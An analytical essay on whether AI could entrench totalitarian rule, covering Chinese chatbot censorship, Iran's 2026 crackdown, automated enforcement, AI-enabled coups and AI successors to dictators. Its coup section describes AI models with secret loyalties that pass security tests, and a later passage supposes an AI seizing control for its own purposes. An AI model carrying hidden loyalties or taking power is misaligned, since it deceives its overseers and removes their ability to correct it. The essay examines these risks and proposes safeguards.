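
Within China, the government can control chatbots directly. Its rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require chatbots that serve the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion. Technical guidance from February 2024 tells developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and to test the model on a random sample of at least 300 of them. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sample. Developers also need a bank of questions that the model should not refuse, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of a similar sample. The government evidently wants chatbots to give acceptable answers on some political subjects and refuse to discuss others.

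Jennifer Pan, one of the scholars Truex interviewed, calls this delegated censorship, in which the state sets the standard and companies have to meet it. China already used this approach for social media. Pan has studied the models' answers and says they changed clearly after the policy came out, when the models stopped answering questions about events and people that China censors.

The censorship works at several levels. Much Chinese text online is censored before a model is trained on it, developers can train a model to refuse some questions, and the app can censor a conversation as it happens. Pan was using DeepSeek to plan a relative's visit to the Great Wall when the conversation turned to Mao Zedong. The app deleted the whole chat, including the ticket prices and opening times.

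Crude deletion of this kind annoys people and shows them which subjects are sensitive, while a fluent answer that leaves something out does neither. As chatbots improve, censorship could therefore become harder to notice, which would probably serve the government better than refusals do.

### Does scarce attention protect people?

Pan is less worried about persuasion than many other researchers because people's attention is limited, however much text AI produces, and every party in an election will use the same tools to compete for it. Experiments in which one AI has a person's undivided attention may therefore be poor evidence of how AI would affect votes. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that most people will continue to see little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. The *Science* study also acknowledges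 that people may not choose to have long political conversations with an AI outside a survey.

This is a good argument about democracies, but half of it fails where the state excludes rivals. China blocks ChatGPT, and competing Chinese companies all follow the same political rules. Competition among them may improve their chatbots, but it won't produce one that voices opposition to the government.

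The point about attention is more convincing, since a government still has to get people to read its propaganda. But people come to a chatbot on their own. A student who asks DeepSeek for help with a history essay is already paying attention, and probably isn't expecting to be persuaded of anything.

Molly Roberts, the other scholar in the interview, argues that AI is recentralising information. Social media had spread it across millions of accounts, but people now take their questions to a handful of models, much as they once relied on a few television channels. Most people in China will use whatever model is easiest to get, so the government can control much of what they learn by controlling a few companies. Pan agrees that whoever controls such models would have a lot of influence, and her optimism depends on people using a diverse set of them.

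Censors can exploit the fact that people cannot read everything. The Chinese government releases large amounts of distracting material, especially in a crisis, a practice Roberts calls "flooding." Officials used to write many of these posts themselves, but AI makes them almost free to produce. If such posts fill social media, people in China may turn instead to chatbots, which the government controls more tightly.

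The government faces disadvantages as well. Pan notes that it would also have to sort through the extra text, and may not benefit overall. Yang finds that past censorship makes AI censors less accurate, especially in a crisis.

### What citizens gain

AI also gives citizens new abilities. Roberts suggests that it could do some of the work of the independent organisations that China has largely suppressed. A villager with a grievance against a local government could have an AI search thousands of official documents for evidence to use in court, without joining a group that the police might break up. Such an AI would resemble the citizen advisors that Dafoe imagined. It would not need to be a foreign model, since a domestic chatbot that refuses to discuss Mao may still be very good at reading land-use contracts.

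Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download and alter them. Pan thinks this lets people remove some of the political limits. People outside the state can also use AI to persuade. In the *Science* experiments, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as GPT-4o once the researchers added the system for choosing replies.

These are real advantages, but they help people understand their situation more than they help them organise to change it. Running a private model takes some skill, and most people will use the app on their phone. A dissident with a persuasive model still has to reach other people through networks that the state watches and censors. Someone who asks a domestic chatbot political questions may also leave a record for the police. Using AI to expose a corrupt local official may suit the central government, which has its own reasons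 for wanting to know about local corruption.

### Belief or silence

A regime can last a long time without convincing many people. In December 1989, officials ordered a crowd to gather and applaud Ceaușescu, as crowds had done for years. Some people began to jeer, and others joined in. Many Romanians had presumably disliked him for a long time, but they had little idea how many others were ready to say so.

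To prevent revolt, then, a ruler mainly has to stop people from learning how many others agree with them. Blocking and flooding can do that without changing anyone's opinion, and so can a chatbot that avoids the subject. Even propaganda that nobody believes can help, because it shows that the ruler is strong enough to make everyone repeat it. The modest conclusion therefore doesn't require a premise as strong as the persuasion premise.

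Public silence can break suddenly, though, as it did under Ceaușescu. It also isn't enough for a totalitarian regime, which by definition tries to control belief. Belief matters most among officials, soldiers and future leaders, who have to carry out the ruler's policies and eventually continue them. The experiments provide little evidence about whether AI could produce that kind of loyalty. The *Science* study followed people for one month after a short conversation, which is very different from growing up with a state-approved chatbot.

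## Force without human consent, and whether a regime could last

A ruler can survive after soldiers and officials stop believing in the regime, as long as they keep obeying. According to the premise about force, AI could make even their obedience unnecessary.

### Why rulers fear their own soldiers

An army strong enough to protect a ruler from rebels is also strong enough to remove the ruler. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. A dictator who keeps the army weak to prevent a coup is more vulnerable to rebels.

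McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that the problem is less severe than it looks, because officers who overthrow a ruler must then defeat whoever was threatening the state. A more serious threat therefore gives officers more reason to stay loyal.

Besides staging a coup, soldiers can bring down a ruler by declining to stop an uprising, as the Romanian army did to Ceaușescu. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, thinks this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies. Such an army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers have little reason to kill for the ruler. The exception is an uprising so radical that it threatens everyone at the top, including the generals.

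Declining to shoot also takes much less organisation than a coup. Plotters have to trust one another and act at the same time, whereas a single soldier can aim high or call in sick.

### Replacing soldiers and officials

Dafoe suggested in 2018 that autonomous weapons could free a dictator from needing soldiers' consent. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised a similar worry in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder, Amodei identifies four tools of oppression: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to a person over years, and AI that advises rulers on strategy. His main concern about the weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". An order to fire on a crowd now passes through many people, any of whom might refuse, while a swarm of armed drones might need only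 one person's approval.

Amodei also expects this soon. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his prediction, from the essay, that AI will be better than humans at almost everything within a few years if progress continues at its current rate, which he admits is not certain.

A ruler needs officials as well as soldiers, and they can be just as unreliable. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an argument made with the security expert Bruce Schneier that dictators can use AI to watch their subordinates more closely or to replace them. China tried closer surveillance with a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments found this intolerable and began withdrawing the system in 2019, so the officials under surveillance still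 had enough power to stop it.

Gunitsky reports that the United Arab Emirates announced this year that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. If that worked in a dictatorship, it would remove people who quietly obstruct bad orders. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, writes that officials who delay, leak and refuse to cooperate have long protected democracy, and expects autocrats to use AI surveillance to find and remove them.

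### Seeing is not enforcing

Jie Lian makes the most direct objection in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, published in the Journal of Democracy in October 2026. AI can identify a ruler's opponents, but somebody still has to coerce them, and that person can shirk, disobey or defect.

Protests over economic hardship began in Iran in December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces. *Iran protest victim* (Chaharmahaliyan, 2026) calls the resulting uprising the largest the government had ever faced. Street cameras had not prevented the protests, so in January 2026 the government's survival depended on whether its forces would shoot.

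Amnesty International collected videos and testimony showing Iranian security forces on streets and rooftops firing rifles and shotguns at protesters, often at the head or torso. They included the Revolutionary Guards (a military force separate from the regular army), the Guards' Basij militia, the police and plain-clothes agents. Most of the killing took place on 8 and 9 January.

Nobody has established how many people died. The government reported 3,117 deaths, but Iran Human Rights had already documented at least 3,428 killings in *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) and considered the true number much higher. The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* cites a human rights news agency that had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January and was investigating another 17,091. The bulletin also gives estimates of 12,000 to 20,000 deaths by mid-January.

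Larger figures come from the press. The Wikipedia article *2026 Iran massacres* cites a Time magazine report of a list of 30,304 deaths registered in civilian hospitals over two days, and an estimate of about 36,500 from Iran International, an opposition broadcaster. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000, which is near the top of the range. Mai Sato, the UN's special rapporteur on Iran, said that nobody could verify either the official figure or the estimates of tens of thousands because the government had shut down the internet (reported by Iran International, 2026). Iran International's *UN probe says Iran protest deaths likely far higher than official figures* reports that a UN fact-finding mission nevertheless concluded that the toll was much higher than the official one and that this was the deadliest crackdown since the 1979 revolution. Several thousand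 deaths is therefore a safe minimum, and tens of thousands is possible.

Some of the enforcers refused to take part, but too few to matter. The Jerusalem Post published an account by a member of the Guards who stopped reporting for work on 8 January. Israel's Channel 12 said that hundreds of junior and mid-level officers had defected. Vilches Arguello repeated the claim in *Iran Regime Defections Mount Amid Crackdown, Trump Threat*, but Israeli television reports of an enemy's collapse should be treated with some caution. One insider told Iran International that regular police seemed less involved in the killing and probably weren't prepared for it on that scale.

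Paine's theory fits this reasonably well. The protesters wanted to end the Islamic Republic, and the Guards could expect to lose everything if it fell. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, tried to change that by promising that Guards and police who had taken no part in repression could keep their jobs. An essay in the Journal of Democracy suggested that the security forces might then see a future for themselves after the regime. But such a promise becomes less attractive after a massacre, because many more of them have taken part in repression and are excluded.

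AI may have helped Iran's government slightly. The security company Recorded Future judges in *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* that AI surveillance "likely facilitated" the crackdown, but doesn't describe machines doing the shooting. The government survived through June, despite American and Israeli attacks.

Iran therefore supports Lian's claim that surveillance cannot replace enforcement, but it gives little reason to expect enforcers to turn against a ruler, since nearly all of Iran's seem to have stayed when they could have defected. A ruler with a large, committed force separate from the army can already kill thousands of people in two days without autonomous weapons. Such weapons would make a bigger difference to a ruler like Ceaușescu, whose army had no strong reason to save him.

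### When machines do the enforcing

Lian's objection gets weaker as machines take over the physical work of repression, and this could happen well before they replace everyone who does it. Suppose a ruler needs 100,000 armed men to hold the main cities. Many of them will have friends or relatives in the crowds they face. If drones reduce the number to 5,000, the ruler can recruit them all from one loyal clan and pay them lavishly. The ruler still needs human consent, but it is much easier to get. A mild version of this has already happened in China, where police departments that bought facial recognition went on to hire fewer officers.

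Drones are better at killing than at ordinary policing. They can watch a street or fire on a crowd, but they can't search a flat, question a suspect or run a prison. A totalitarian state does a lot of this work, so it would need capable robots or many obedient people even if it had an unbeatable drone army.

Automation would also do more to prevent refusal than coups, Paine's two forms of disloyalty. It could almost eliminate refusal, because a machine that works as designed will fire when ordered. A general who wants to seize power today has to win over other officers, and each conversation risks exposure. If the army consisted of machines, a plotter might need only the access codes or control of a software update. Fewer people would be able to threaten the ruler, but each would be more dangerous because they would need less help.

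Gunitsky calls the engineers who run such systems "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes deposed them. The engineers decide which warnings reach the ruler and could delay an alert during a coup without anyone in the palace noticing. Russia already gives its programmers special treatment. When they began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government offered them draft deferments and subsidised mortgages.

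Most dictatorships can't build the best AI systems themselves, so some of the systems that keep them in power will be foreign. OpenAI and Oracle, both American companies, are to operate the UAE's flagship data centre. In June 2026 the American government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic shut the models off for everyone until the order ended on 30 June. A dictator whose police depended on those models would have had to do without them until then.

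However, this objection has the same weakness as Lian's. Gunitsky expects AI systems to need human engineers for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who thinks they will soon run themselves. AI already does a lot of programming. If it can also maintain and retrain military systems, the ruler will depend less on engineers and more on the AI's obedience.

### From democracy to one-person rule

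Autonomous force would also make it easier to end a democracy. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, examines how one person or a very small group could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. It focuses on AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attacks. According to Forethought's summary, the people most likely to attempt such a coup are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the companies that build the most advanced AI.

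Coup plotters normally need soldiers to follow them and officials to keep the government running, and most people in a democracy would refuse. Such refusal, which threatens a dictator in the guardianship dilemma, protects a democracy. A president could get around it by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to the president personally rather than to the law.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI project might train a model that appears to serve everyone but is loyal to the project head. Forethought gives the example of military robots that pass their security tests. The armed forces would then deploy robots loyal to the plotter. The plotter wouldn't need to hold public office, but the hidden loyalty would have to go undetected in every inspection.

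A third risk is that a few officials or executives could have exclusive access to AI that is far better at planning, persuasion and hacking than anything available to others. They could then build up power for some time before attempting a coup, and nobody else would have comparable tools to detect or resist them.

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for each danger. AI companies should have enforceable rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. Governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted model could not control all of them. These safeguards have to be in place before anyone tries to seize power, and many of them depend on the cooperation of the people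 most likely to try.

Democracies could also lose these protections gradually. Tokson argues in Lawfare that AI policing reduces the checks on executive power and concentrates that power in fewer people, and that these effects are already visible with today's fairly primitive systems.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in the United States has tested whether an AI company can limit how the military uses its model. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of military work.

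Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human control, and that AI could assemble scattered, legally obtained data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon argued that it had to be free to use its tools for any lawful purpose, and that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote that the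 ruling still stood in mid-November.

The limits that companies set on the use of their AI look like a weak protection against a determined government. Anthropic could refuse a government's request, much as a general can refuse an order, but the government could punish it and buy from someone else. A refusal would work better if every leading company made it, or if the limits were written into law.

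The Pentagon's position also has merit. If a company can restrict what an army does, its chief executive has power that no voter granted, and Davidson and colleagues count such executives among the most likely coup plotters. A company veto guards against a president who wants an obedient machine army, but it also gives the company more control over the army. It would be safer to bind both the president and the company by law than to trust either of them.

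### Caplan's dilemma

Even a totalitarian ruler who could use force without human consent would eventually die and would still face foreign states. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that these two problems make each other worse.

Caplan thinks the main obstacle to a long-lived totalitarian regime is succession, because the regime lasts only if each new leader remains committed to it. The surest way to maintain that commitment is to isolate future leaders from freer and richer countries. But an isolated state misses out on trade and new technology, and eventually becomes too weak to compete. If it opens up, its next generation of leaders learns how other people live, and some of them lose faith. A world government would avoid this dilemma because there would be no freer countries to compete with or to hide from its future leaders, so Caplan considers it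 the most dangerous route to permanent totalitarianism. A world made up entirely of totalitarian states, like the one in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, might avoid it too.

Gorbachev's reforms fit this argument well, but North Korea and China fit it less well. North Korea chose isolation and became very poor, but its nuclear weapons protect it from richer enemies. China has traded with free countries and sent students to them for more than four decades, yet its rulers have recently become stricter. China was not clearly totalitarian for most of that time, so it is an imperfect counterexample, but a regime still seems able to escape the dilemma for several decades.

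AI could make it easier for a regime to shut out foreign ideas. A closed country with AI systems that can do scientific research would have less need to send its best students abroad. AI tutors could teach the ruler's heirs while leaving out facts that are inconvenient for the regime. The regime would still need advanced chips and models, which few countries can produce alone.

### An AI that outlives the ruler

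80,000 Hours describes the more radical solution, an AI successor. A human successor has ambitions and doubts, and may have long hated the old leader, whereas software can be copied exactly. The regime could store many copies of the AI in different places, compare them regularly, and use the others to restore any copy that had changed.

For this to make a regime permanent, at least three other things have to hold.

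To last, a totalitarian regime must have no stronger rival. It may not need to conquer the world at first, since nuclear weapons already deter invasion. But over several centuries a freer state could develop weapons or defences that make the deterrent useless, so the regime would have to match other states' technology indefinitely or stop them from advancing.

The AI must also obey reliably, including in situations the ruler never imagined, and developers cannot yet guarantee this. If the original AI misunderstood its instructions, even perfect copies will contain the same mistake. An AI powerful enough to run a country after its ruler's death could also take control for its own purposes. That might be just as permanent and terrible, but it would not preserve the ruler's aims.

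Finally, the people who control the AI must not split. If it obeys whoever holds the access codes, the ruler's death will start a fight over the codes. An AI that follows fixed instructions and takes orders from no living person would avoid that fight, but nobody could correct it. The ruler would also have to build it while still alive and trust it not to act before the ruler's death. Many dictators have avoided naming a successor because they did not trust one to wait. Dividing control among several AI systems would reduce the risk of betrayal by any one of them but make a split possible again.

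### Five per cent and below one per cent

Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. 80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism below 1%. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that Caplan is at least five times as worried.

Caplan's 5% estimate is for a totalitarian world government that lasts at least a thousand years. Stable totalitarianism requires neither a world government nor such a long rule, so it should be more likely, other things being equal. Caplan also allows a thousand years for the regime to appear. If the risk were spread evenly over that time, it would be about 0.5% per century, so a forecaster could accept Caplan's estimate and still put the risk for any one century below 1%. But we have no good reason to expect an even spread, particularly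 if AI makes this century unusual.

Both figures rest on judgement, because no totalitarian regime has lasted a century or governed the world, and so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Caplan acknowledged that such numbers are harder to refine than estimates of asteroid impacts. He wrote long before language models existed, and paid more attention to technologies such as genetic screening for obedience and longer lives for leaders.

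Small changes in judgement greatly change the overall estimate. Suppose a powerful totalitarian regime with advanced AI already exists, and someone gives it a 50% chance of meeting each of the three conditions, given that it has met the others. The chance of meeting all three is then 12.5%. At 20% each, it is 0.8%. Nobody has evidence that could settle which figure is closer to the truth, and both leave out the chance that such a regime arises at all.
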